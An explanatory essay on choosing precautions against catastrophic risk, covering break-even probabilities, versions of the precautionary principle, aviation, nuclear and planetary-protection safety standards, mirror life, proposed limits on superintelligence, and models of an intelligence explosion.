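To use it for human extinction, someone has to put a money value on lives. Economists usually do this by looking at what people pay to avoid small risks, as the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a public lecture, explains. If people will each pay $5,000 to remove a one in a thousand chance of death, a thousand of them will together pay $5 million for each death prevented. At that value, the lives of eight billion people come to $40,000 trillion. A precaution that costs $10 billion and fully prevents extinction then breaks even at

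10¹⁰ / (4 × 10¹⁶) = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷

or one in 4 million.

People can usually agree on the price of a precaution more easily than on the size of the loss. The $40,000 trillion estimate counts only people alive now. Counting future generations could make the loss a thousand times larger and lower the break-even probability to one in 4 billion. How much they add depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists reduce the value of future benefits. According to the lecture, at a 5% rate one life today is worth more than eight billion lives 500 years from now.

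Most precautions reduce a risk without eliminating it. A precaution that lowers the probability from *p* to *p*′ is worth buying when *p* − *p*′ is more than *C*/*L*, which is one in 4 million for a $10 billion precaution. The 2022 tournament's median estimates of extinction from AI, 0.38% from superforecasters and 3% from experts, are both so far above this threshold that the disagreement hardly matters. Even on the lower estimate, the precaution would only have to remove about one part in 15,000 of the risk, and the buyer needs to know whether it would remove that much.

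Deciding how much to spend in total takes more information, because the answer depends on the size of the risk and on how quickly spending reduces it. The lecture reports the economist Charles Jones's model of spending to reduce the existential risk from AI. In some versions of the model, spending 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight. In his main version, the justified amount is above 8% under the same assumption.

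### Above, below or across the line

One of the fuel laboratory's two chemists puts the chance of disaster at one in ten million, and the other puts it at one in 10,000. If the city has a million people, the loss is $5 trillion at the same value per life. The table shows whether each chemist would choose a precaution at different prices, assuming that it would fully prevent the disaster and that no other precaution is available.

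| Cost of the precaution | Break-even probability | First chemist (1 in 10 million) | Her colleague (1 in 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1 in 50 million | Take it | Take it |
| $50 million | 1 in 100,000 | Go without it | Take it |
| $1 billion | 1 in 5,000 | Go without it | Go without it |

At $100,000 the whole range of estimates lies above the break-even probability, and at $1 billion all of it lies below. In both cases the chemists can agree on what to do even though they disagree about the risk by a factor of a thousand. They need to settle that disagreement only when the range includes the break-even probability, as it does at $50 million.

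A bound is sometimes enough to decide without an estimate. The laboratory's 300 clean tests put the risk below 1%, if the big block behaves like the small samples. A precaution that cost $100 billion would break even at a 2% risk, so the bound alone shows it isn't worth buying. But an upper bound can't justify taking a precaution, because the true probability might be zero. To justify one, the chemists need a lower bound or an estimate, though a very rough one will do if the precaution is cheap.

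Kent derived 120 expected deaths from the strangelet bound for Brookhaven's collider. At $5 million per death, that comes to $600 million. The bound would have been enough to justify running the collider for someone who valued the experiment at more than that and who counted a small chance of killing everyone as no worse than the same expected number of separate deaths.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends similar reasoning for regulators who know the range of possible benefits but not the probabilities within it. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should adopt it. He concedes that the method fails if a technology's harms could be anything from zero to human extinction and its benefits are just as open-ended.

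A rough forecast does not settle the $50 million case either. The precaution is worth taking at the ordinary average of the chemists' estimates (one in 20,000), but not at their geometric mean (one in 300,000). Another old rule is that, when there is no information, all possibilities should be treated as equally likely. Sunstein calls this arbitrary because nobody in that position has any reason to think they are equally likely.

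### Precaution without a probability

Several rules are meant to settle such cases, and most are versions of the precautionary principle, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* summarizes as "better safe than sorry". Part of the motivation is that regulators often disregarded possible dangers from substances such as asbestos because nobody had proved that they caused disease, and by the time someone had, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992 says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The declaration does not explain how to tell whether a measure is cost-effective when the probability of damage is unknown.

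The philosopher Henry Shue (2015), in *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, gives a more definite rule. He argues that people ought to act promptly when three conditions hold together:

- The possible loss is massive.
- Its likelihood passes a threshold, because people understand the mechanism that would cause it and can see the conditions for that mechanism accumulating.
- The costs of prevention are not excessive.

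The condition about likelihood replaces a probability estimate. Shue calls it an "anti-paranoia requirement" because it excludes merely imagined dangers. The fuel would meet it if the chemists understood how a runaway reaction starts and their production line made purer fuel every year. Shue stresses that an unknown probability is not necessarily small. Once the conditions hold, he thinks people should keep reducing the danger until doing more would cost too much or they find compelling evidence that the probability is low.

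The weak point is the cost condition, and Shue acknowledges that more needs to be said about it. Fifty million dollars is little compared with the loss of a city, but a city might face hundreds of dangers that meet the other two conditions, each with a remedy at that price. Shue's rule provides no way to choose among the remedies if the city can't afford them all.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has proposed a related rule, which Sunstein discusses. Suppose one option will bring you either $100 or a bullet, and another will bring you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the probabilities, it seems sensible to choose the option whose worst outcome is less bad, a rule known as maximin. Gardiner would use maximin only when there are no reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable but realistic, and the decision-maker cares little about what she gives up by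 avoiding it. Sunstein objects that the last condition makes the rule almost trivial, since anybody would pay $1 to remove an unknown risk of catastrophe. In real policy disputes, people usually care a great deal about what they would give up.

### The ruin argument

The essayist Nassim Taleb and his co-authors offer a reason to treat some risks differently even when the probabilities are known. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, compare humanity to a gambler who can't return to the table after losing everything. If each exposure to a danger has probability *p* of causing total ruin, the chance of ruin after *n* exposures is

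1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each exposure carries a one in 10,000 chance of ruin, the chance of ruin is 63% after 10,000 exposures and more than 99% after 50,000. Someone who accepts the risk once because it is small has the same reason to accept it again, and if they keep accepting it, they will almost certainly be ruined eventually. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

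They also argue that the loss is infinite because the harm continues forever. Dividing the cost of a precaution by an infinite loss gives a break-even probability of zero, so no benefit could justify the risk. They apply this reasoning only to harm that could spread worldwide and never be undone. They thought genetically modified crops carried such a risk and called for severe limits on them, but considered the harm from nuclear power comparatively contained. Gardiner had also used modified crops as an example, and by 2024 Sunstein thought that example looked "badly out of date".

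The argument about repetition is convincing for standing policies. A government that approved one experiment a day, each with a one in 10,000 chance of ending the world, would have about a 63% chance of ending it within 28 years. The argument is less convincing for a single experiment, or for a danger that people learn to control. If each exposure were half as risky as the one before, starting from one in 10,000, the total chance of ruin would stay below one in 5,000 however many exposures followed.

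Treating the loss as infinite creates a different problem. Infinity times one in a billion equals infinity times one half, so if every available option carries some risk of ruin, the calculation can't show that the safer ones are better.

### Conflicts with ordinary rules of choice

Most defenders of precaution accept some trade-offs between catastrophic risk and ordinary benefits. In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that this makes the precautionary principle incoherent as a rule for choosing between options. Stefánsson (2018) proved Peterson's result from weaker assumptions in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*.

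Under one version of the principle, people should reject an option if it is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to cause an equally bad catastrophe, provided that neither catastrophe has a negligible probability. Stefánsson combines this with the assumption that a large enough ordinary benefit can make up for some small but non-negligible increase in the risk of catastrophe. He notes that most people support AI research on such grounds. Many scholars have warned of catastrophic risks from AI, but the research could also reduce road deaths and improve medical diagnoses.

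Suppose an extra risk of one in 10,000 is enough to trigger the principle, but one in 100,000 is not. A government prefers a policy that adds a risk of one in 100,000 and brings large medical benefits to doing nothing. A more ambitious policy adds the same risk again and brings further benefits, so the government prefers that one. After ten such steps the extra risk reaches one in 10,000, and the principle requires the government to prefer doing nothing to the last policy, even though it preferred each policy to the one before. This violates transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C.

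Another version rejects an option when its risk is above a fixed threshold and the alternative's is not. This version can satisfy transitivity, but its verdict on a whole plan can contradict its verdicts on the parts. Suppose the threshold is one in 10,000, and farmers apply to use twenty chemicals, each with an independent one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. A regulator who considers them one at a time will approve them all. Together they carry a risk of about one in 5,000, so the same regulator would have to reject the full set, even though the chemicals do not interact. To apply the rule consistently, she would have to judge every chemical that anyone will ever propose at once. (Thresholds for ignoring small risks have a similar problem when people divide a disaster into pathways.)

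Some philosophers objected that Peterson's proofs assumed too much, because the principle is meant for cases where people can't compare all the probabilities or can't say how much ordinary benefit is worth a given amount of catastrophe. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that a conflict remains without those comparisons. He assumes only that at least one option in any set is acceptable, and that in at least one pair of options, the sufficiently riskier one is acceptable. The principle forbids an option whenever it is sufficiently riskier than the other option in the pair.

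Stewart's proof is a few lines long because the two requirements contradict each other almost directly. A defender of precaution who never allows such a trade-off can consistently reject the second requirement. The results therefore limit how far a defender can combine precaution with ordinary trade-offs, but they do not refute precaution. Daniel Steel, one of the leading defenders of precaution, told Stefánsson that he understood the results as identifying which standard principles he has to reject.

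### How defenders reply

Steel had also objected to Peterson's assumption about trade-offs. He argued that when people can only sort outcomes into grades such as "good" and "catastrophic", nobody can say what benefit would exactly offset a given increase in risk. Stefánsson's version avoids this objection because it needs only a benefit large enough to offset the increase.

Other defenders give up trade-offs. Bartha and DesRoches (2021), in *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities*, propose ranking options by their chance of catastrophe and using ordinary costs and benefits only to break ties. "Lexical" refers to the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The rule satisfies every standard requirement of expected utility theory except continuity, which implies that a good enough prize can justify some chance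 of even the worst outcome. Bartha and DesRoches defend the rule partly as a practical approximation for urgent decisions in which nobody can specify the probabilities and values precisely, and they do not insist that values really have this structure.

Stefánsson, in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, replies that such a rule needs a line between catastrophes and lesser harms. Suppose a government deciding on a pandemic lockdown counts 10,000 patients in intensive care as a catastrophe. Some economic gain could justify risking 9,999 patients, but no gain could justify any increase in the chance of 10,000. If the government makes the line vague to avoid this result, the rule either permits a cycle of choices, as in the transitivity example, or leaves the government with no permissible choice.

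Human extinction is a better case for the rule, since Stefánsson grants that extinction may differ in kind from near-extinction. But applied to extinction, the rule would have stopped the Large Hadron Collider if critics had raised the judged probability of disaster by any amount, whatever the scientific benefits. Applying the rule only above a minimum probability would prevent that, but a tiny change in the evidence could still stop the collider by pushing the risk just over the minimum.

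Stewart suggests a compromise that still allows trade-offs. The decision-maker first keeps only the options that are best on at least one of the probabilities she considers reasonable. She then works out each remaining option's expected result on the probability least favourable to it, and chooses the option with the best such result.

Suppose the reasonable probabilities for the fuel run from one in ten million to one in 10,000. Heating the block without a precaution then has an expected loss of between $500,000 and $500 million, while the precaution costs $50 million whatever the probability. Each option is better at some probabilities in the range, so neither can be ruled out. The highest expected loss is $500 million without the precaution and $50 million with it, so following the rule means paying for the precaution.

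In a choice like this one, the rule amounts to taking the precaution unless the upper bound is below the break-even probability. The break-even probability becomes the exclusion standard, which anyone who wants to forgo the precaution has to meet. But ignorance alone can make the upper bound high. If the city relied only on the 300 clean tests, the bound would be 1% and the city would have to pay up to $50 billion under the rule. Before any tests, the bound would be 100% and the city would have to pay up to the full $5 trillion. The rule therefore works only if people have some other reason, such as Shue's condition about mechanisms, to leave extreme probabilities out of the range.

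### When the precaution is also dangerous

Sunstein points out that precautions can create uncertain risks of their own and eliminate very large benefits, whereas the discussion so far has treated them as costly but safe. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions as fast as possible would raise energy prices and could push many people into poverty. Removing every worst case associated with AI would mean losing large gains in health and safety. In Stefánsson's example, solar geoengineering, a deliberate attempt to cool the planet, might make a climate catastrophe less likely while making some unforeseen disaster more likely.

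If a precaution fully prevents one catastrophe but has probability *q* of causing another of the same size, it is worth buying only when

*p* > *q* + *C*/*L*

Suppose the $50 million precaution is to heat the block on a remote island, and the lorry has to pass another city of a million people on the way to the port. If there is a one in 200,000 chance of a runaway reaction there, the break-even probability rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 67,000. If nobody can put a useful bound on the danger of the journey, a rule against any option where catastrophe remains possible would forbid both the journey and heating the block at home. It might even forbid giving up the new fuel, if the old one has serious dangers too.

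Defenders can reply that their rule applies to the overall chance of catastrophe, so it rejects a precaution that adds more danger than it removes. This reply is sound, but it requires comparing the two dangers. A bound on one of them is then enough only if it is lower than a credible estimate of the other. The comparison need not be numerical, however. Stefánsson notes that a decision-maker may have good grounds for judging one danger greater than another even if she can't say how probable either is.

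Money spent on one precaution is also unavailable for others. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and as many hazards that are terrible but not catastrophic, some with a 90% chance of happening. If the society followed maximin, it would spend first on the possible catastrophes and might have nothing left for the hazards that were very likely to happen. He recommends asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by eliminating it. People can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities.

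Sunstein thinks maximin can be reasonable when the worst case is far worse than the alternatives and avoiding it costs relatively little. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses his earlier "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" to argue that governments may regulate AI without conclusive evidence that it threatens human existence. It also quotes his advice to choose the methods that minimise costs, which still requires some estimate of how well each method works.

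### Waiting for better evidence

People who can't decide whether to act against a risk or go ahead despite it can sometimes wait. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open while information arrives "quasi-option value", and a one-off comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves it out. *Metis AI* (2026), a paper about tasks that resist automation, credits Arrow and Fisher with formalising the concept in 1974.

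The fuel laboratory could measure the missing constant before deciding whether to pay the $50 million. We assume the measurement would show for certain whether the production line can reach the critical purity. If it can't, the chemists can safely heat the block in the city, and if it can, they will pay for the precaution.

The first chemist puts the chance that the line can reach the critical purity at one in 10,000. Without the measurement, she would go ahead at once, with an expected loss of $500,000. With it, she has a one in 10,000 chance of needing the $50 million precaution, an expected cost of $5,000. The measurement is therefore worth $495,000 to her. Her colleague, who puts the chance at one in 100, would buy the precaution if he couldn't measure. With the measurement, his expected cost falls from $50 million to $500,000, so it is worth $49.5 million to him. If the measurement and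 the delay together cost less than $495,000, both chemists should want to wait, even though they disagree about what to do without the measurement.

Waiting has no such value when no result could change the decision, or when the answer would arrive too late. It also matters which step people postpone. The city stays safe while the chemists delay heating the block, but a government that delays a precaution while the danger grows may lose its chance to prevent the disaster. The US government's guidance on regulation, which Sunstein quotes, allowed agencies to defer a decision while they gathered data but warned that delay has costs. Sunstein adds that agencies would often need the missing information to calculate those costs.

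Shue thinks the last opportunity to prevent a disaster can come decades or centuries before the disaster. His example is the West Antarctic ice sheet. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did not consider its collapse likely in the 21st century. Shue read research from 2014 as showing that an irreversible collapse had already begun and would probably take 200 to 300 years, and that the ice may have started to thin decades before anyone noticed. He stated this more firmly than some of the scientists did, since the title of one study he cites describes a collapse only as "potentially under way". But his argument requires only a serious chance that the point of no return will pass before scientists can recognise it.

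An expensive precaution can be irreversible as well. A city that builds a sea wall can't recover the money if the sea rises less than feared. Irreversibility can therefore be a reason either to act now or to wait, depending on which mistake would be harder to undo and how soon useful evidence will arrive.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a mathematical model to compare pausing AI development for safety research early with pausing later. Early research can protect people during more of the development that follows, but it may apply less well to later, more capable systems. If half of what researchers learn stays useful after each unit of progress in capability, a quarter stays useful after two units. Later research may also be more productive, because stronger models can help with it. But developers who wait leave people less protected from the systems they build in the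 meantime.

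## Standards for proving safety, and who has to meet them

Regulators can't do a new cost-benefit analysis for every aircraft part or spacecraft, so they usually write an exclusion standard in advance and ask the developer to show that the design meets it. Many of these standards include a very low probability limit, but in practice they depend at least as much on design rules.

### One in a billion flight hours

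The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a failure catastrophic if it would kill more than one person, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Its guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), limits the probability of each such failure to about one in a billion per flight hour.

The figure comes from the British regulators who assessed Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in the aircraft's systems caused 10% of them. They therefore wanted all such faults together to cause less than one accident in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

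10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹

If an aircraft had 1,000 possible catastrophic failures, each could meet the limit while the total was ten times too high.

Demonstrating this reliability by testing would take billions of hours, so engineers instead draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of smaller failures that would lead to the disaster. They then calculate the disaster's probability from the failure rates of the parts. Because data on the parts are imprecise, the FAA may accept a result up to three times the limit.

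Manufacturers must do more than meet the numerical threshold. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer calculates it to be. If experience shows that a failure can happen, it isn't acceptable even if its calculated probability is one in a billion. But for very simple and conventional equipment, the FAA may accept engineering judgement without any calculation.

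The FAA also leaves out some risks that it can't quantify. Passengers may have to evacuate an aircraft in so many situations that nobody can calculate the probability of each, so the FAA instead requires particular design features or reliability tests for some emergency equipment. It also considers it infeasible to quantify pilots' errors. The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft designed under both the numbers and the design rules have been acceptably safe. That record is good evidence for using the two together, but it does not show that the calculated probabilities are accurate.

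### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear regulators had more trouble introducing calculated probabilities. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) promoted nuclear power, and its officials wanted to convince the public that meltdowns were very unlikely, but they had almost no record of meltdowns from which to estimate the probability. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), fault trees from NASA and aircraft manufacturers offered a way to estimate it without that record. Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine of the AEC's staff spent three years and $3 million applying them to reactors.

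The NRC, which had taken over reactor regulation, published the study in 1975. In its press release, the NRC stated that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities, and that the chance of a reactor accident killing a person living near a plant was one in five billion a year.

Critics attacked the calculations so strongly that the NRC appointed an outside review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In 1978 the group praised the method and called the study the most complete picture available of reactor accidents. But it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and it found that the study had greatly understated the margins of error. The data were often too sparse, and the study could not quantify common causes that would disable several safety systems at once. The group also found that the executive summary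 gave a more favourable impression of reactor risks than the study justified.

In January 1979 the NRC's chairman sent Congress a statement that accepted these findings (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. Its staff could still use the numbers to compare designs or find out which accidents mattered most, but not as the main basis for any decision. When they compared nuclear power with other risks, they had to mention how hard it is to be confident in estimates far below anything experience can confirm.

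*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which defends earlier reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, disputes the criticism that the study was too optimistic, arguing that its numbers were probably quite pessimistic and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

Two months after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The study had identified small coolant leaks and operator mistakes as important causes of meltdowns, and both contributed to the accident. The accident was good evidence for the study's account of how accidents happen but weak evidence about the study's probabilities, because one accident is little basis for estimating such a low rate. Official inquiries called for more use of risk assessment, and engineers gradually returned to it, mainly to find weaknesses in reactors.

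### Goals that are not limits

In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals based on the principle that nuclear power should not add significantly to the other risks people face. For someone living near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. A similar goal covers cancer. Engineers also use a simpler figure, a one in 10,000 chance per reactor per year of severe core damage. NRC (2000) records that its advisory committee had recommended making that figure a fundamental goal. The commissioners rejected a proposal to make preventing core damage a safety goal, and they asked staff to state in the policy that safety goals are "goals" and not limits.

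A reactor's licence therefore depends largely on engineering requirements, such as several layers of protection and an analysis of specified accidents. A new rule for advanced reactors gives applicants even more freedom by letting them propose their own measures of risk. During the public consultation, one commenter asked for a numerical limit on acceptable risk, and another asked for the 1986 health goals to be written into the rule. NRC (2026) refused both requests, replying that the health goals were one acceptable approach and that no single requirement decides whether a plant is "safe enough". The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* objects that the rule never clearly defines acceptable safety, which leaves applicants uncertain about what they have to show.

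### Keeping other worlds clean

Microbes carried from Earth could spoil the search for life elsewhere, and material brought back might conceivably harm life here. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, maintains a voluntary policy on both dangers, with different limits for different missions (COSPAR, 2026).

| Mission | Limit |
|---|---|
| Orbiter or lander at an icy world | Less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing a living organism to a place warmer than −28°C within 1,000 years |
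| Mars orbiter | At most a 1% chance of hitting Mars in the first 20 years and 5% in the next 30, unless it is as clean as a lander |
| Mars lander | At most 500,000 bacterial spores in total |
| Mars lander that looks for life | At most 30 spores on its surfaces, or on the parts that handle samples |

No known organism from Earth can multiply below −28°C. The spore limits for landers grew out of an earlier aim of keeping a probability below one in 10,000. Nobody can observe such a probability, but technicians can grow spores from a spacecraft in a dish and count them.

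The limit for an icy world, spread evenly over 1,000 years, is one in ten million a year. That is a thousand times lower than the core damage figure for a reactor, although a meltdown could kill people and a contaminated moon would mainly harm science. Each committee chose a number that seemed achievable and cautious in its own field, so the standards do not consistently reflect how bad different disasters would be.

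COSPAR's policy puts the burden of proof on the mission team. Every icy world gets the stricter treatment unless the team shows, using worst-case assumptions about a crash, that the chance of any part of the spacecraft reaching a place warm enough for microbes to reproduce within 1,000 years is below one in 10,000. Scientists planning a European mission to Jupiter's moon Ganymede showed that material would take at least 7,000 years to reach such a place. The same argument would be very difficult to make for Europa, another moon of Jupiter, because it may have water close to the surface. Missions there will probably have to reduce the number of microbes on board and estimate how many would survive the journey. *Europa Clipper Planetary Protection Probabilistic Risk Assessment Summary* (Cowing, 2024) describes NASA's requirement for one such mission.

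For samples returning to Earth from small bodies and icy worlds, the policy uses six questions instead of a probability. One is whether most of the evidence indicates that the body never had liquid water. The team must keep the sample sealed unless at least one answer is yes, and "uncertain" counts as no. If the seal fails on the way home and the team can't sterilise the sample, the spacecraft should not return.

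### Safety cases

COSPAR also recommends that space agencies and companies provide a reasoned argument that they have met its objectives, in effect a safety case for the mission. A safety case divides the claim to be proved into smaller claims until each one rests on a test, a calculation or a stated assumption.

For the fuel laboratory, the main claim might be that heating a one-tonne block in a particular chamber has less than a one in a million chance of poisoning the city. The supporting claims would be that a runaway reaction needs fuel of at least a certain purity, that the production line can't reach that purity, and that the gauge measuring the purity is accurate. A critic can attack one of these claims, such as the one about the gauge, and everyone can see which conclusions depend on it. If the laboratory later wants to heat ten tonnes, or to buy fuel from another supplier, it needs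 a new case.

Under a detailed rulebook, the regulator decides what evidence to collect, whereas with a safety case the developer chooses the argument and the regulator judges it. Safety cases suit new technology that has no rulebook yet, but they also let developers argue towards the answer they want. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died, even though the aircraft had a recent safety case. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it.

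### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can make two mistakes, blocking something safe or permitting something disastrous. Blocking a project is a precaution that costs whatever the project was worth, so the break-even probability applies here too. If poisoning the city would cost $5 trillion, a fuel worth $5 billion should pass when the risk is below about one in 1,000. The safety office's standard of one in a million would make sense for a fuel worth only $5 million. Anyone who sets an exclusion standard therefore assumes a value for the activity, even if they never mention its benefits.

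The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept one. He thought this should depend on how serious a mistake would be. For example, he thought people should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. He concluded that scientists have to make value judgements as part of their work.

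Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decision to others, who may use the same result for several purposes. Rudner had anticipated this reply and answered that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted that the evidence supports that number. Jeffrey's division of labour works well when there is a reliable probability to report, but less well for exclusion arguments, in which scientists have to choose how pessimistic to make their assumptions. When Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed in 1946 that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would fuse, they were partly deciding how much caution a threat to the atmosphere deserved.

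The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence doesn't settle the question. If the best evidence puts the risk from the fuel anywhere between one in 10 million and one in 10,000, nobody can show whether it is above or below one in a million. The laboratory must then wait if it bears the burden, but may go ahead if the safety office does. The burden also affects who pays for research. A developer who can't proceed without evidence has a reason to collect it and usually knows the system best, but also has a reason to present the evidence favourably.

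### Mirror life

In December 2024 a group of scientists asked that their own field bear the burden of proving safety. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life on Earth builds its proteins and DNA from only one form of each component. Chemists can make mirror images of some of these molecules, and biologists had hoped eventually to build a whole mirror bacterium. Immune systems recognise many microbes by their molecules' shapes, so they might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect it either.

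Most of the scientists had been sceptical at first, but they could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that the danger is not real. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that the group included two Nobel laureates and Kate Adamala, who had previously worked towards making mirror cells. She said that building one no longer depended on breakthroughs that might never happen, and that she could list the remaining steps.

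Some of the signatories said in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they usually defend researchers' freedom and do not call for bans lightly. Researchers, funders and policymakers later signed an appeal that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". In a Think Global Health article, some of those involved thought that voluntary restraint by scientists would not be enough. If the technology became available, they wrote, it would be hard to stop a determined person from using it to do great harm. They therefore want governments to turn the appeal into lasting policy.

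This standard is stated in words, without a numerical threshold, and people may disagree about what counts as convincing. But researchers can investigate much of the danger without creating the organism, for example by testing how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules. We also lose relatively little by waiting, because nobody yet depends on mirror bacteria and chemists can still develop drugs from mirror molecules.

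### Superintelligence and Russell's limits

A statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 applies similar reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost all mental tasks. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Under the second condition, even a system that every expert considered safe would remain banned without strong public support.

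*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) counts 800 signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not sign, though both signed a 2023 letter that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. These choices can be consistent, because someone can want to reduce the risk without agreeing to stop until there is consensus.

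Consensus is an awkward exclusion standard. The statement does not specify how many scientists must agree, so a few determined doubters might keep the ban in place indefinitely. Experts who all rely on the same flawed argument could also lift it too early. People disagree far more about how much would be lost by wrongly blocking superintelligence than by wrongly blocking mirror life, since many expect enormous benefits from superintelligence.

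Russell reasons that if people accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Shortform (2025), summarising a podcast interview, gives his limit as less than one in 100 million a year. Russell concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

That conclusion implies a present risk of about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. The article also quotes estimates of 10% from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and 25% from Amodei. If Pichai's 10% referred to the next ten years instead of a century, the risk would be about 1% a year and Russell's ratio would be ten times too small.

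Russell's starting point of one in ten million is also a thousand times stricter than the core damage figure that US regulators use. If he had started from their figure and again made the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times stricter, his limit would have been between one in 100,000 and one in a million. A risk of 0.1% a year would still be at least 100 times too high. His factor of 10 to 100 is lenient, though, because extinction would kill far more than 100 times as many people as a meltdown. Kent scaled his limit for colliders by the number of deaths, and it is at least a million times lower than Russell's.

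Someone who distrusts every estimate of extinction risk can reject Russell's ratio and still accept his limit, because a lack of reliable estimates doesn't show that the risk is below that limit.

### Can any new technology meet such a standard?

One objection is that a new technology has no record, so its developer cannot show that it meets a limit of one in a billion. The Wright brothers could not have met today's FAA standard in 1903. If they had needed to, nobody would have gained the experience that later made flying safe. A strict burden of proof on new technology can also protect older, more dangerous technology that never had to meet it.

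Defenders can point out that the regulators with the strictest numbers don't ask for such a record. The mission to Ganymede was new, and its planners met COSPAR's standard with an argument about how slowly material moves through ice. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, European regulators plan to apply the one-in-a-billion limit to electric vertical-takeoff aircraft that carry passengers over cities. But these examples involve well-understood physics or engineering. Fault trees work for aircraft because engineers know how the parts fail and can keep many failures independent. It is much less clear what would take the place of the parts in a fault tree for an AI system smarter than its designers.

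Developers can also introduce a new technology in stages. When there is too little data on a novel aircraft system, the FAA lets the manufacturer build extra caution into the design or analysis and relax it as evidence from service comes in. A regulator could also set a different limit for each level of harm. The FAA already allows minor failures to be up to a million times as frequent as catastrophic ones, and NDTV quotes Russell urging governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence from AI. Developers could then learn from small failures, as aircraft designers did, without proving everything in advance.

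Learning in stages works only if the early failures are survivable and resemble the later ones. Early aircraft crashes killed a few people at a time and revealed weaknesses that engineers could fix. If a mirror bacterium escaped and spread, people might have no chance to correct the mistake. Whether learning in stages would work for AI depends largely on whether dangerous abilities would appear gradually enough for developers to notice them and stop.

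## Whether an intelligence explosion can be ruled out

If AI systems speed up the research that produces more capable AI systems, dangerous abilities might appear too quickly for developers to notice them and stop. Researchers call a runaway version of this loop an intelligence explosion, and nobody has yet ruled one out. The most detailed measurements so far, made at Anthropic in 2026, indicate that AI is speeding up AI research, but they do not show whether the research will keep accelerating.

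### How the loop could run away

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But his argument is incomplete, because each machine might improve on the last by less and less, and progress would then fade.

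To find out when that would happen, researchers have borrowed a model of discovery that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how they adapt it. In Jones's model, technology grows at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures the returns to added labour. If it were 1, twice as many researchers would make discoveries twice as fast, but it is usually lower because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

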